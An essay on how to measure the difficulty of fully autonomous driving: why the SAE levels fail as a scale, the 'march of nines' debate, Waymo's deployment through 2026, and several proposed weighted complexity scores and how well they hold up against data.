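# Measuring the difficulty of full autonomous driving, and judging progress towards it

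## What full autonomous driving is, and what it would mean to measure its difficulty

In autonomous driving, a computer system drives a road vehicle. The system senses its surroundings through cameras, often with radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), decides what to do, and works the steering and brakes. A fully autonomous system could drive wherever and whenever a typical human driver could, with no person standing by to take over. Nobody has built one. Driverless taxis carry the public every day in parts of more than a dozen American cities, but people who follow the industry disagree about how much of the full problem those taxis have solved, partly because there is no agreed unit for measuring it.

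### The levels and the operating domain

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a document by an engineers' association that the industry knows by its number, J3016. Its six levels differ in who does what, the human or the system. Levels 0 and 1 cover ordinary cars and single aids such as adaptive cruise control. The other four are these:

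- Level 2: the system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road and corrects it. The system that Tesla sells to car owners as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) belongs here. A Tesla may finish a long trip without the driver touching the wheel, and it is still Level 2, because watching remains the driver's job.
- Level 3: the system does all the driving under stated conditions. The human may look away but must take over when the system asks. SAE International's example is a feature for slow, stop-and-go freeway traffic.
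- Level 4: the system does all the driving under stated conditions and also copes with its own failures, if need be by bringing the car to a safe stop. Nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to drive. A taxi run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, is the standard example.
- Level 5: the same, without the stated conditions. A Level 5 car could take a family from a Phoenix suburb to a farm in Vermont in January, by whatever public roads lay between.

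Level 5 allows some limits on when and where a car can drive. The car is judged against a "typically skilled human driver", so it may pull over and wait out a white-out, a flood or glare ice. It also only has to cover its own region of the world. A car that could drive on every road in the United States would still qualify if the law kept it out of Canada.

The "stated conditions" of the lower levels make up the operating domain, which the standards call the operational design domain. It consists of the roads, places, speeds, weather and hours for which the maker designed the system. In Dallas, for example, Waymo opened its service to anyone with its app in August 2026, according to its *From the road* (2026). The company had not yet begun driverless tests on the city's freeways and was still testing its cars at the terminals of Love Field airport. The domain for passengers was therefore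 a part of Dallas, excluding its freeways.

SAE International notes that a company may limit its system's domain for business reasons, such as revenue or its appetite for risk, so a small domain does not prove that the system is weak. A service map shows where a company has chosen to operate, and its cars might be able to drive in other places too.

### Whether the levels rank difficulty

In the 2021 edition of its taxonomy, SAE International describes the levels of driving automation as "nominal, rather than ordinal". The numbers serve as names and do not rank the levels by merit, technical sophistication or order of arrival on the market.

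The drafters' own comparison shows why. Airport shuttles that run on a fixed course behind physical barriers have been Level 4 systems for decades, yet a Level 3 system that has to handle open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather faces a much higher technical bar. The level depends on the human's role, but most of the difficulty comes from the domain. The drafters acknowledge that these are two separate axes, which they combined into one set of levels for simplicity.

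Two domains can still be compared if one contains the other. Driving acceptably in the larger is at least as hard, since it includes everything in the smaller. Level 5 contains every Level 4 domain on the public roads of its region, so it is at least as hard as any of them. But containment doesn't show how much harder the larger domain is. Phoenix by day is contained in Phoenix by day and night, which is contained in Level 5, yet adding night driving could cover half the difference in difficulty between Phoenix by day and Level 5, or a thousandth of it. Containment also can't rank two domains when neither contains the other, such as the freeways of Phoenix and the side streets of Boston.

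A level also reflects the manufacturer's intent. Levels are "assigned, rather than measured", in SAE International's words. The manufacturer normally assigns them, and no complete set of tests could conclusively verify one. A prototype intended to be Level 4 is still Level 4 while a test driver sits at the wheel and corrects it. A system designed for Level 5 would not drop to Level 4 because it met one road it could not drive. A reader who sees "Level 4" in an announcement therefore knows what the company is building, but not whether there is a person in the driver's seat.

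In *Of the SAE's robocar "levels" only level 4 will be meaningful*, a 2016 post on the blog 4brad, Brad Templeton complained that people will read numbered levels as a progression despite such disclaimers. He proposed dropping the levels and classifying the roads and conditions that a car can handle instead. That seems right, and it is close to what a measure of difficulty would need. His argument against Level 5 is weaker. His example was a safari guide who left the road to follow a leopard over rocks and young trees, a skill that no company has reason to build. But J3016 covers only publicly accessible roads, so Level 5 never required that skill.

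SAE International has since revised the document. The new edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), briefly describes Level 5 as automated driving "under all conditions in which humans can drive". It also states that it is not a safety standard.

### Driverless taxis at the end of 2026

Waymo runs the largest driverless service in the United States. At the start of September it operated in 14 cities, though its taxis covered only part of each (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14*, 2026). Las Vegas followed two weeks later (Popa, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*, 2026), when Waymo still had no permit for the London service it had planned for that month. Bloomberg's estimates add up to more than 3,600 cars, with service areas ranging from about 50 square miles in Dallas to more than 340 in Phoenix (reprinted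 in Der letzte Führerscheinneuling, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, 2026). In October Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five areas (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). The firmest figures come from California's regulator, whose data show 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). Waymo reports that by August its cars had driven more than 200 million miles with no human driver (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*). Amazon's Zoox opened driverless rides to the public in Las Vegas in 2025, and Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in Chinese cities. All of these services are Level 4, and no company offers Level 5.

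### Four quantities that people confuse

The figures in that picture are of different kinds, and claims about progress often switch between them, so four quantities need separate names.

| Quantity | What it describes | What can change it while the others stay put |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | How much any system must handle to drive acceptably in a given domain | Snow, or a stricter idea of "acceptably" |
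| Performance | How well one version of one system drives in that domain | New software |
| Exposure | How many miles the system has driven there | The same cars running for longer |
| Deployment | How many cars and cities a company serves | Money to buy cars, or a permit |

Difficulty and performance are the hardest pair to separate. Suppose one company reports a serious error every 100,000 miles on wide, dry suburban streets, and another reports one every 20,000 miles in an old city centre with snowy winters. The first company's system may be better, or its streets may be more than five times as easy. A single figure from each company isn't enough to tell which. To find out, someone would have to run one company's system on the other's streets, or a third system on both.

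Performance is also specific to a version of the software. *Workshop Report* (Greer, Griffor and Wollman, 2019) explains that engineers usually correct a neural network by adding training data, and that the new data may make it worse at a test it had already passed. The report describes a 2019 meeting at the US standards institute NIST, where more than 110 people from industry, universities and government discussed how to measure the safety of automated vehicles. How much retesting each update needs was an open question at the meeting.

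Miles of exposure are either supervised, with a human in the vehicle who watches and can take over, or driverless, without one. Waymo argues that there is no substitute for driverless miles, because human supervisors may unconsciously resolve situations that the system would otherwise have had to face. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, since Tesla's customers accumulate supervised miles, but the reasoning holds up because when a supervisor brakes early, nobody finds out what the car would have done. By Hubbard's account, nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. Those miles still test the driving, but they don't measure demand for rides.

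Another distinction within performance is between safety and competence. A car left parked in a garage never hits anyone, but it cannot take anyone to work. It has zero crashes per year, while its crashes per mile are undefined because it has driven no miles. Even a low crash rate per mile does not establish competence, since a shuttle that moves at walking pace along one empty lane could cover thousands of miles without a crash and be no use anywhere else.

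The methods that the NIST participants discussed also don't measure which trips a system can complete. Greer and colleagues describe two basic approaches. In a rule-based assessment, experts define safe driving as a set of rules and test vehicles against them. Intel's Mobileye has one such model, with rules such as keeping a safe following distance and yielding instead of taking the right of way. In a statistical assessment, analysts follow vehicles over millions of miles and extrapolate from how often they break safety rules. A parked car breaks no rules under the first approach and adds no violations under the second. Both are reasonable ways to judge safety, which was the purpose of the meeting, but a claim about full autonomous driving also needs a record of which trips the system completed and which it refused or abandoned.

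Like the parked car, a real service can avoid some crashes by not driving. A Level 4 taxi may stop when it cannot go on, and its operator may keep it off difficult roads. Both choices can be sensible, but they can also improve the safety record without improving the driving. Waymo's crash figures, like any operator's, cover only the trips it accepted on the roads it chose.

### Three tests of a validated measure

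A measure of difficulty would be a rule that assigns a number to an operating domain. Anyone can invent such a rule, but it should pass three tests to count as validated.

1. Do different raters or methods give the same score? Two teams working apart should score the same hundred routes in nearly the same way. So should two methods, say a panel of driving instructors and a program that reads maps and traffic data. Agreement is necessary but cheap: two teams could agree perfectly on the number of traffic lights, and traffic lights may have little to do with difficulty.

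2. Does the score predict where systems fail, including systems and places that played no part in building it? A score fitted to one company's errors in San Francisco will match those errors, because someone fitted it to them. In a fair trial the researchers fix the score first. Then they take a different company's system to, say, Houston, and see whether its errors cluster where the score is high.

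3. Does it predict the work still needed? If a system's present domain scores 40 and full autonomous driving scores 100, the missing 60 should correspond, at least roughly, to some amount of engineering time, data or money. A score could pass the first two tests and fail this one. A thousand hard situations might share a single fix, while one stubborn situation might take years.

An everyday measure shows that the third test can be met. Hill walkers judge a route by its length and its climb. A paper map, a phone and a surveyor's wheel give much the same distance. Naismith's rule, which a Scottish climber proposed in 1892, allows an hour for every three miles and another hour for every 2,000 feet of ascent, so a nine-mile walk with 2,000 feet of climbing should take about four hours. The rule works tolerably well for walkers and hills that Naismith didn't know. It also gives the work remaining,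 so a walker with three level miles to go has about an hour left. Bog and deep snow make the rule less accurate, but walkers know this and allow for them.

As a difficulty scale, the SAE levels fail all three tests. An outside rater cannot determine a car's level by testing it, because the level depends on what the manufacturer intended. The level does not predict failure either, since a shuttle in a fenced-in area is Level 4 and a system for open roads in the rain may be Level 3. Nor does it show how much work remains before the next level, because SAE International rejects fractional levels such as 4.7.

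## The argument that nobody can say how hard the problem is

Several critics of the industry argue that nobody can know how far Waymo's 200 million driverless miles go towards Level 5. Their argument has three steps, and each depends on a condition that a reader could dispute.

1. Progress towards a goal is the distance covered divided by the total distance. This works only if one unit fits both, and if everything done so far counts towards the goal. A method that succeeds only on streets that engineers have prepared one by one could add millions of miles without bringing Level 5 any closer.
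2. Nobody knows the total distance to Level 5. The argument needs more here than the lack of an exact figure. A walker nine miles along an unmapped path doesn't know its length, but if a shepherd assures her that it is under twelve miles, she has done at least three-quarters of it. For Level 5 there must be no shepherd.
3. So no amount of distance covered shows that the goal is near. This follows if dividing by the total is the only way to tell. The walker might also come over a rise and see the inn.

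Expert estimates have not established the total difficulty, partly because it is often unclear what they estimate. In 2019 Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project before it became Waymo, spoke of a process lasting "30 to 50 years". In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks took this as a forecast for Level 5. One of his readers replied by citing other interviews, in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and then a gradual spread over the following decades. Brooks's interpretation makes the figure a measure of how hard the problem is, but if the reader is right, it mostly reflects how long a country takes to replace its cars.

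### Problems that reveal their size slowly

The software engineer Steve Newman argues in *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023) that nobody could have known the total in advance, because with some problems people have to solve the early parts before they can find out what the later parts are. A car has to keep to its lane before it can go out on the road and encounter windblown rubbish, and it has to cope with rubbish before it can cover enough miles to come across fire crews. Newman knew of nobody who had predicted that people would disable driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. He also cites a car run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, that drove into a construction site and stopped in wet concrete.

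The paradox in his title is that progress raises the estimate of the problem's size. Suppose engineers believe a job has 100 parts, solve 50 of them, and in doing so discover another 100. Despite that work, the share they have solved falls from a half to a quarter.

This is a good account of why driverless cars arrived so much later than their makers promised, but it doesn't establish how large the problem is or that the discoveries will never end. If they are becoming rarer, a company could see it in its own records, because new kinds of trouble would turn up less and less often per mile. Newman also allows that a problem can turn out smaller than it looked. People once assumed that a machine would have to master thinking to play chess, and then programmers found a method that had little to do with thinking.

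Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is also uncertain, but for a different reason. In 2023, after losing about a dozen bets on how soon driverless taxis would spread, he wrote that people wrongly treat driving as an easy problem for AI. He thought it could be as hard as being an engineer or a scientist, or harder, and that we really don't know. He argued that evolution has made humans excellent at perceiving the world and reacting to it quickly, so tasks that use those abilities feel easy to us even if they are hard for a machine.

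Brooks ranks the two in the opposite order. He regards driving as a very low bound on human-level intelligence, because a machine with general intelligence could certainly drive, but a machine that drives might be able to do little else. Both men know AI well, but neither cites a measurement of difficulty, because none exists. A validated measure would at least narrow a disagreement this large.

### Safety on chosen streets

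Yarrow Bouchard's *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* (2025) makes the most detailed case that Waymo's record cannot show how close full autonomous driving is. Bouchard doesn't deny that Waymo's cars may crash less often than human drivers, but objects that the low crash rate comes from a combination of software, remote helpers and selected streets, while the humans used for comparison drive everywhere without helpers. Nobody outside Waymo has data on how its cars would perform without helpers on streets it had not selected. Bouchard expects that ten million of them, deployed all over the world with no human assistance, would crash far more often than people do.

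Bouchard also suspects that Waymo's engineers fix difficulties street by street, so that ten times the area might need something like ten times the engineers. If so, the first step of the argument fails in a way that hurts the optimists, because Waymo's miles would not count as progress towards a car that can drive anywhere. Bouchard presents this only as a suspicion, since Waymo discloses little about its methods. It is just as hard for outsiders to tell why Waymo sets its boundaries where it does. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, guessed that Waymo avoids areas with poor phone signal, then admitted that he was making it up.

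Bouchard also had expected that enough data from enough cars would produce a system that drives anywhere. But Tesla progressed slowly despite having more cars collecting data than anyone, so Bouchard concludes that Waymo, with a far smaller fleet, is very unlikely to do better. One reader objected that the computer in Tesla's cars has too little memory for a large model, so the idea has not been fairly tested. Bouchard answered that Tesla could put bigger computers in a few test cars and would have strong reason to show the results if they were good.

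Neither can settle the matter by reasoning about what Tesla would have shown. Even if Bouchard is right about Tesla, the performance of one company's method with one set of sensors is weak evidence about how hard full autonomous driving is.

### The march of nines

In October 2025 Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress in self-driving is a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% makes two, 99.9% three, and so on. His rule is that "every single nine is the same amount of work". If that rule held, it would answer the argument that nobody can say how hard the problem is, because it would be a useful implicit measure of difficulty that converts a gap in reliability into an amount of work.

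Suppose a system makes a serious error once every 10,000 miles, and the target is once every million miles. The error rate has to fall by a factor of 100, or two nines. The size of this gap doesn't depend on the unit. Over ten-mile trips, the rates are one error in 1,000 trips and one in 100,000, which are still two nines apart. But the number of nines the system has already achieved does depend on the unit, since it has four nines per mile and only three per trip.

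The rule works as a measure only if the domain stays the same, since adding snow or a new city can reduce the number of nines, and if people agree on what counts as a failure. In The Technium's *The March of Nines*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly estimates that human drivers cause an injury about once per million miles and a death about once per 100 million. By his estimate, matching human drivers would take six nines per mile if a failure means an injury and eight if it means a death.

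The hardest condition to meet is that removing nine-tenths of the remaining failures must take as much work when failures are very rare as when they are common. One reason to doubt this is that each tenfold drop in the failure rate means driving ten times as many miles to see the same number of failures. An engineer who wants to see ten failures needs 100,000 miles of driving when they happen once every 10,000 miles, and ten million miles when they happen once every million.

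Kelly calls the equal-work version "workplace folklore" and reports that some technologists believe in the tenfold version. He puts Waymo's spending so far at about $25 billion. If that money bought five nines at the same price each, two more would cost $10 billion. If each nine cost ten times as much as the one before, two more would cost about $2.5 trillion. Kelly forecasts another $25 billion and at least another decade. Neither version leads to that forecast unless one also knows how many nines are left, and he says only "several".

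Nobody appears to have tested the rule on driving. A test would need one company's failure rate on a fixed set of roads for each version of its system over several years, and the hours and money spent on each version. No company is known to have published such a series. Karpathy's account of his own experience is too vague to use instead. He said that in his five years at Tesla the team went through "maybe three nines or two nines", and that he didn't know which. Three nines in five years is one every 20 months, and two is one every 30. A system four nines short of its target would need just under seven years at the first rate and ten at the second.

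The nearest thing to a test is a mathematical analysis by Mobileye's technology chief and chief executive, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*. They analyse a small neural network that learns from one example at a time. Nine-tenths of the examples are of one common type with two equally correct answers, much as a driver can often pass an obstacle safely on either side. Each example of this type records only one of the two answers, chosen at random. The other tenth is made up of many rare examples, each with a single right answer.

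Common examples go on disturbing the network after it has learned them, because each one pushes it towards whichever answer happened to come up. Over T examples these pushes add up to noise that grows with the square root of T. The useful signal from a rare example with probability p grows in proportion to p times T. It exceeds the noise only when T is on the order of 1/p², so an example ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much data. Lowering the overall error rate means learning rarer and rarer examples, so the data needed grows even faster. With one moderate assumption about how frequencies fall off, each further nine takes 10,000 times as much data as the one before. With a heavier tail, it takes ten billion times as much.

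These numbers don't transfer directly to cars. The network has a single hidden layer and never drives anything, and the model counts training examples, not engineers' work. Engineers can simulate a rare situation or show it to the network far more often than it occurs, which breaks the relation the result depends on. Mobileye also competes with companies that train one network on recorded human driving, the approach that the analysis counts against. Still, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua show that equal work per nine is not a general law of machine learning. If it holds for driving, something about the way engineers work must be the reason. One possibility is that data and computing power grow tenfold in about the time that each nine takes. Each nine would then take about as long as the last, even though the effort rose steeply.

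A change of method could also break the rule by delivering several nines at once. Patel made this case to Karpathy, arguing that much of the old work went into basic perception and common sense, and that general AI models now come with a good deal of both. Karpathy wasn't sure how much they provide without extra work. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at Waymo, the company with the most driverless miles, is also sceptical. He said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that safe deployment at scale takes more than better AI, because even the best models hallucinate and a car cannot go back and redo its response. He was criticising rivals who rely on a single AI system, so this is partly a sales argument, but it also means that part of the total work lies outside the model, in checking it and guarding against its mistakes.

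### Meeting a bar without measuring the problem

One reply to the critics is that a company can show it has solved the problem without knowing how hard the problem is. It could take the human crash rate as its benchmark and drive enough miles to show that its cars crash less often. For Level 5, a tester could draw trips at random from all the trips people make in a country, in every season, and measure both the crash rate and the share of trips the car completes. A system that matched human drivers on both would have reached Level 5, however hard that turned out to be.

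This reply is sound but limited. A pass shows that a system can drive itself in the domain where it was tested, and a fail gives very little indication of how long the remaining work will take. Someone also has to decide how well a system must drive to pass. Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, raised this problem years ago in IEEE Spectrum's *Toyota's Gill Pratt on Self-Driving Cars and the Reality of Full Autonomy*. He asked whether society would accept cars that were 1% better than human drivers, or would want them to be 10% or ten times better, and he didn't know.

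Some people define success as something other than Level 5. A reader of Bouchard's essay who works on robotaxi regulation proposed counting a robotaxi service as a success if many consumers preferred it to other transport, it was safer and less polluting than what it replaced, and it covered its costs. The service could still use remote helpers and run only in a restricted domain. Karpathy's standard is self-driving so widespread that people no longer need a driving licence. Waymo could be fairly close to the first standard, but it clearly has a long way to go to meet the second. People disagree about how much is left partly because they have different standards in mind.

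### If nobody knows, "nowhere near" has no support either

The argument also weakens the case of people who use it. If nobody knows how hard the whole problem is, the fraction solved so far could be large or small, so the argument gives no reason to think the goal is far away. Yet Karpathy says that self-driving is "nowhere near done", and Bouchard's title makes almost the same claim.

The 2026 newsletter post *Is Tesla Still Faking It?* is more consistently agnostic. It treats three possibilities as at least plausible: Tesla has solved the problem and is being careful, it is making real progress towards a solution, or its cars would crash about every 13,000 miles without supervision.

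The sceptics have a partial answer. They can show that full autonomous driving is not solved without measuring its difficulty, because one counterexample is enough. A car that needs a remote helper or can't serve most of the country is a counterexample for Level 5. Showing that the problem is not nearly solved takes more, and Newman's paradox may help a little. If people discover the hard parts late, their estimates of the difficulty at any moment will tend to be too low. Elon Musk's prediction in 2015, reported by Brooks, that Teslas would have complete autonomy by 2017 fits this pattern. The pattern is a good reason to distrust an optimistic date, but a much weaker reason to believe a pessimistic one, because nobody knows how much to correct for optimism.

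### What happened after the sceptics wrote

In 2025 the sceptics also pointed to how few cars had been deployed. Karpathy called deployment "pretty minimal" and thought Waymo ran few cars because they were not economical. Bouchard noted that Waymo had about 600 vehicles in 2020 and 2,000 in August 2025, out of 280 million registered in the United States, and said the level of deployment was roughly unchanged in five years. Bouchard asked why the company was not putting out many more cars if it had solved the problem.

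Waymo put more cars on the road during 2026. Stumpf reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026) that it had roughly 4,000 by October, and cites a report by the news site Semafor that the company wants 8,000 by the end of the year. Compton reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) that Waymo opened its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, after tens of thousands of people had signed up. Waymo gave 50% more rides in California that month than a year earlier, according to Hubbard.

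The growth was uneven. Waymo stopped driving on freeways in the spring for more than two months, and its record September in California was only about 8% above its weekly peak in April. Remote staff helped its cars at the same rate per mile in the third quarter as in the second.

So anyone who took 2025 to show a stall was wrong, but Bouchard's more specific claims have held up better. Bouchard wrote that Waymo planned to build only about 2,000 more vehicles in 2026, which is close to what it had added by October. Bouchard also saw essentially no chance that self-driving cars would make up 1% of American vehicles within five years. Waymo's 4,000 cars make up about 0.0014%. If the company met its target for 2027 and then kept multiplying its fleet by five every fourteen months, it would reach 1% in the middle of 2031, several months after Bouchard's five-year period ends.

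None of this shows the total distance to Level 5, since deployment can grow without any gain in performance. But Bouchard treated a small fleet as a sign that the problem was far from solved. Anyone who reasons that way has to either accept a fast-growing fleet as some evidence in the other direction or stop counting the small fleet as evidence.

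## Scoring the difficulty of roads and situations directly

The critics' argument would be much weaker if someone could reliably score the difficulty of an operating domain. In *All Roads Are Not Created Equal* (2020), Ro Gupta of the mapping company CARMERA asked developers to tell regulators how complex their chosen roads are, using a measure that outsiders could understand. He listed factors it should include, such as pedestrian density, weather and the frequency of construction work, but did not say how to combine them. He also wrote that most leading developers already compare the complexity of different places internally. If he is right, companies may have better scores than any they have published.

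Most published scores use the same method. Someone lists the features that make driving hard, rates a road or situation on each, weights each rating by the feature's importance, and adds up the results.

### A complexity factor for a whole domain

The plainest example comes from Paul Perrone, who runs a robotics company. In *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2024) he forecasts when various kinds of driverless vehicle will arrive, and for that he needs a figure for the difficulty of each domain. His complexity factor is

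γ = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + w₄c₄

Each c is a rating from 0 to 1 and each w is a weight. Weather has a weight of 0.3, traffic density and road complexity 0.25 each, and speed range 0.2. A vehicle that drives only in fair weather gets 0.2 for weather, and one that drives in all weather gets 1.0. Perrone chose the weights himself and did not compare the factor with any record of failures. He lists "more detailed and validated methods" for assigning the scores as future work.

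Perrone doesn't follow his own formula. Because the weights add up to 1, the factor can never exceed 1, yet he says that a figure above 1 could describe a dense, chaotic city. In his forecasts, he gives each kind of vehicle a factor directly, without ratings: 1 for consumer cars, 0.9 for robotaxis, 0.5 for delivery vans, 0.4 for highway trucks and 0.2 for mining vehicles. But under the formula, a truck that drives at motorway speeds in all weather would get about 0.5 from weather and speed alone, without counting traffic or the road. A second rater who followed the formula would not arrive at Perrone's number, so the factor does badly on the first test, agreement between raters.

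Perrone does at least attempt the third test, whether a score predicts the work still needed, by multiplying the required test miles by the factor. He estimates that a consumer car needs ten billion miles of real and simulated testing, which takes ten years at a billion miles a year. A delivery van, with a factor of 0.5, needs five years. He assumes that the miles needed are proportional to the factor and offers no evidence for this.

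Another assumption has a much larger effect than the complexity factor. The largest complexity factor is only five times the smallest, whereas Perrone's assumption that a fatal truck crash kills five people and a fatal car crash kills one multiplies the truck's test miles by about 56. That is the main reason his model puts the broad use of driverless trucks in 2253. The model also puts robotaxis in 2081, fourteen years after consumer cars, although Perrone describes the robotaxi's domain as a subset of the consumer car's. A domain cannot be harder than a larger one that contains it, so something other than difficulty must determine the order.

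### How the weights decide the order

Suppose a rater uses Perrone's four dimensions to compare a sunny suburb with a snowy motorway. The suburb has fair weather, but it also has children, cyclists, parked cars and awkward junctions. The motorway has heavy snow, light traffic, a simple layout and high speeds. These ratings seem fair:

| | Weather | Traffic | Road layout | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
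| Sunny suburb | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Snowy motorway | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With Perrone's weights, the suburb scores 0.06 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.49. The motorway scores 0.27 + 0.075 + 0.05 + 0.16 = 0.555, so it is harder.

Moving a tenth of the total weight from weather to road layout, so that weather counts for 0.2 and layout for 0.35, raises the suburb's score to 0.55 and lowers the motorway's to 0.485. This reverses their order, although neither road has changed. Moving just 0.05 is enough to make them tie. An engineer who has watched cars misjudge turns across traffic might well prefer the new weights, and one who has watched snow cover a lidar might prefer the old ones. Neither can show that the other is wrong without data on where systems fail.

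Some comparisons don't depend on the choice of weights. If one road rates at least as high as another on every dimension, it can't score lower under any positive weights. For example, a snowy suburb always scores above a sunny one with the same streets and traffic. But containment already settles many comparisons of this kind. A weighted sum is most needed when two roads are hard in different ways, and then the ranking depends on the weights.

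Adding the ratings also assumes that each difficulty counts the same regardless of the other conditions. Snow that hides the lane markings may matter little on a straight, empty road and a great deal at a five-way junction, but a sum adds the same number of points for it in both places.

### Expert weights and simulated crashes

Asking more people can make the weights less arbitrary. Ponn, Breitfuß and colleagues (2020) did this in *Identification of Challenging Highway-Scenarios for the Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, using drone footage of some 110,000 vehicles on a 420-metre section of German motorway. They wanted to score the situation itself, regardless of how well anyone drove in it, so that the same score would apply to every automated vehicle.

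They first excluded every vehicle that never had to react to another, leaving 67,455 situations. They then rated each frame of the footage on 13 attributes, including the number of surrounding vehicles, how predictably those vehicles moved, how much of the road they hid, and how long the driver had to brake. A situation's score is the weighted sum of these ratings in its most complex frame.

The weights came from a survey in which 25 experts in the safety of automated vehicles said how much each attribute mattered. Twenty of them also watched videos of 20 situations and rated the complexity of each from low to high. Experts can give different weights depending on how they are asked. Weights based on what they called important reproduced their video ratings less well, so the researchers settled on a compromise.

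In at least one case, the score separates difficulty from performance. Other researchers had identified one driver's situation in the same footage as critical. Ponn and colleagues gave it 0.37, close to the average of 0.38, because the traffic was moving at about 20 kilometres an hour and there was plenty of room to swerve. By their account, the human driver had reacted poorly in a situation that was not very hard.

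They also checked the score against crashes. They built a simple driving system in simulation, with cruise control, lane keeping, emergency braking and lane changes, and ran it through the 650 situations with the lowest scores, the 650 nearest the average and the 650 with the highest. Then they removed the runs with crashes that were not the system's fault. The system crashed in 2 of the 645 remaining low-scoring situations (0.3%), 13 of 595 average ones (2.2%) and 22 of 416 high-scoring ones (5.3%). The crash rate was about 17 times as high in the most complex group as in the least complex.

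This is better evidence than most scores have, because the weights came from experts and not from the crashes that the score then predicted. But the researchers tried only one system, and it was crude. The other vehicles in the simulation replayed their recorded movements and could not react, so they often drove into the test car. The researchers therefore had to discard 234 of the 650 most complex situations, compared with five of the least complex. The score's attributes describe only the surrounding vehicles, not weather, road layout or pedestrians. Ponn and colleagues conclude that the results prove the metric's validity. The results support it for one simple system on one kind of road, which goes only a small way towards meeting the second test.

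### Weights that change with the task

*Diverse Complexity Measures for Dataset Curation in Self-driving* (Sadat, Segal and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that scores driving footage to save money on labelling, rather than to measure difficulty. The researchers, most of them at Uber's former self-driving unit, estimate that labelling the objects in one hour of camera footage could cost around $150,000, so a company has to choose which footage to label. The program scores 25-second clips on the curves and crossings of the lanes, the traffic lights, the hilliness of the road, the number, variety and movement of other road users, and the car's own manoeuvres.

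The researchers used separate sets of weights for perception and motion forecasting, which they tuned by trial, because the same situation can be hard for one part of driving and easy for another. A car waiting at a red light beside a busy junction has plenty to perceive and many movements to predict, but almost nothing to plan. At an almost empty junction where one other car wants to cross, perception is easy and planning is the main challenge. A single figure for the whole driving task would also require deciding how much each part counts.

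Models trained on the chosen clips did about 6% better on average than models trained on clips chosen in other ways. The score was less good as a measure of difficulty. The researchers made an "easy" test set by picking clips at random and a "hard" one with their own method. On average, the models detected objects slightly better in the hard set, whichever training clips they had used. Their forecasts of other road users' movements were usually a little worse there. The clearest sign of difficulty was that the forecast paths of vehicles ran into one another more often on the hard set in 16 of 18 comparisons. The method also picks some clips for variety rather than for high scores, which may blur the difference between the two sets.

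### Scoring a system against its requirements

A different approach is to measure how far a system exceeds what a place demands. Gyagenda and Roth (2023) call the result the "degree of autonomy" in *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*. They divide driving into seven capabilities: two kinds of position control, two of speed control, heading control, object detection and local path planning. Each capability i gets two ratios. Reliability Rᵢ is the variance that the requirements allow in the system's errors, divided by the actual variance. Responsiveness Sᵢ is the response time allowed divided by the actual response time. With n capabilities,

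degree of autonomy = n² ÷ [1/(R₁S₁) + 1/(R₂S₂) + … + 1/(RₙSₙ)]

A car that only just meets all seven requirements scores 7. If the car halves the typical size of every error without getting faster, each R becomes 4 and the score rises to 28. All capabilities count equally unless the user supplies weights.

The paper tries the formula on two invented vehicles, without data from real cars or crashes. Vehicle A scores 27.5 on motorways but does not meet the requirements for built-up areas. Vehicle B scores 23.5 on motorways and 19.2 in built-up areas.

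The score measures performance, so the difficulty of a road has to be judged from the requirements. These are stricter in town for most kinds of control. A vehicle may misjudge its position along the road by 1.40 metres on a motorway but by only 0.29 metres in a built-up area. The requirement for object detection is 95% in both places, although a town has far more to detect. Gyagenda and Roth derive the driving requirements from the geometry of the road, so snow would not change them. A car that slid on a snowy motorway would score lower, but the motorway would count as no harder than a dry one.

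### Newer scores from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has added more scores without settling who should choose the weights. *AgentDrive* (2026) is a benchmark whose scenarios are written by a language model. Its designers define easy, medium and hard levels by numerical thresholds, such as a minimum time to collision, and give these to the model as it writes the scenarios, so the labels record what the designers consider hard. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) proposes a common scheme for sorting test scenarios by complexity and risk, so that researchers can compare different test methods. That would help create the shared vocabulary that Gupta asked for, but raters who use it could still be wrong about which situations a machine will fail in.

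More ambitious is the competence score that Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), at a Dutch research institute, describe in *What Did I Learn?* It takes account of what a system has practised:

competence = coverage × (1 − complexity)

Coverage is the number of training examples of the same kind of scene divided by the number the researchers count as enough, capped at 1. Complexity is the average of three ratings, one for the variety of things in the scene, one for obstacles on the road, and one that combines the car's speed with the number, closeness and type of moving road users. If 2,000 examples count as enough, and the training data has 1,000 of a kind of scene whose complexity is 0.4, competence is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3.

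Braat and colleagues calculated the score from driving data recorded in Singapore, trained a planner on that data, and tested it on data from Boston. The second test calls for this kind of trial in a new place. The planner's errors tended to be smaller where competence was higher, but the correlations were between −0.09 and −0.10, so the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in errors. The share of badly wrong predictions even rose at first as competence increased.

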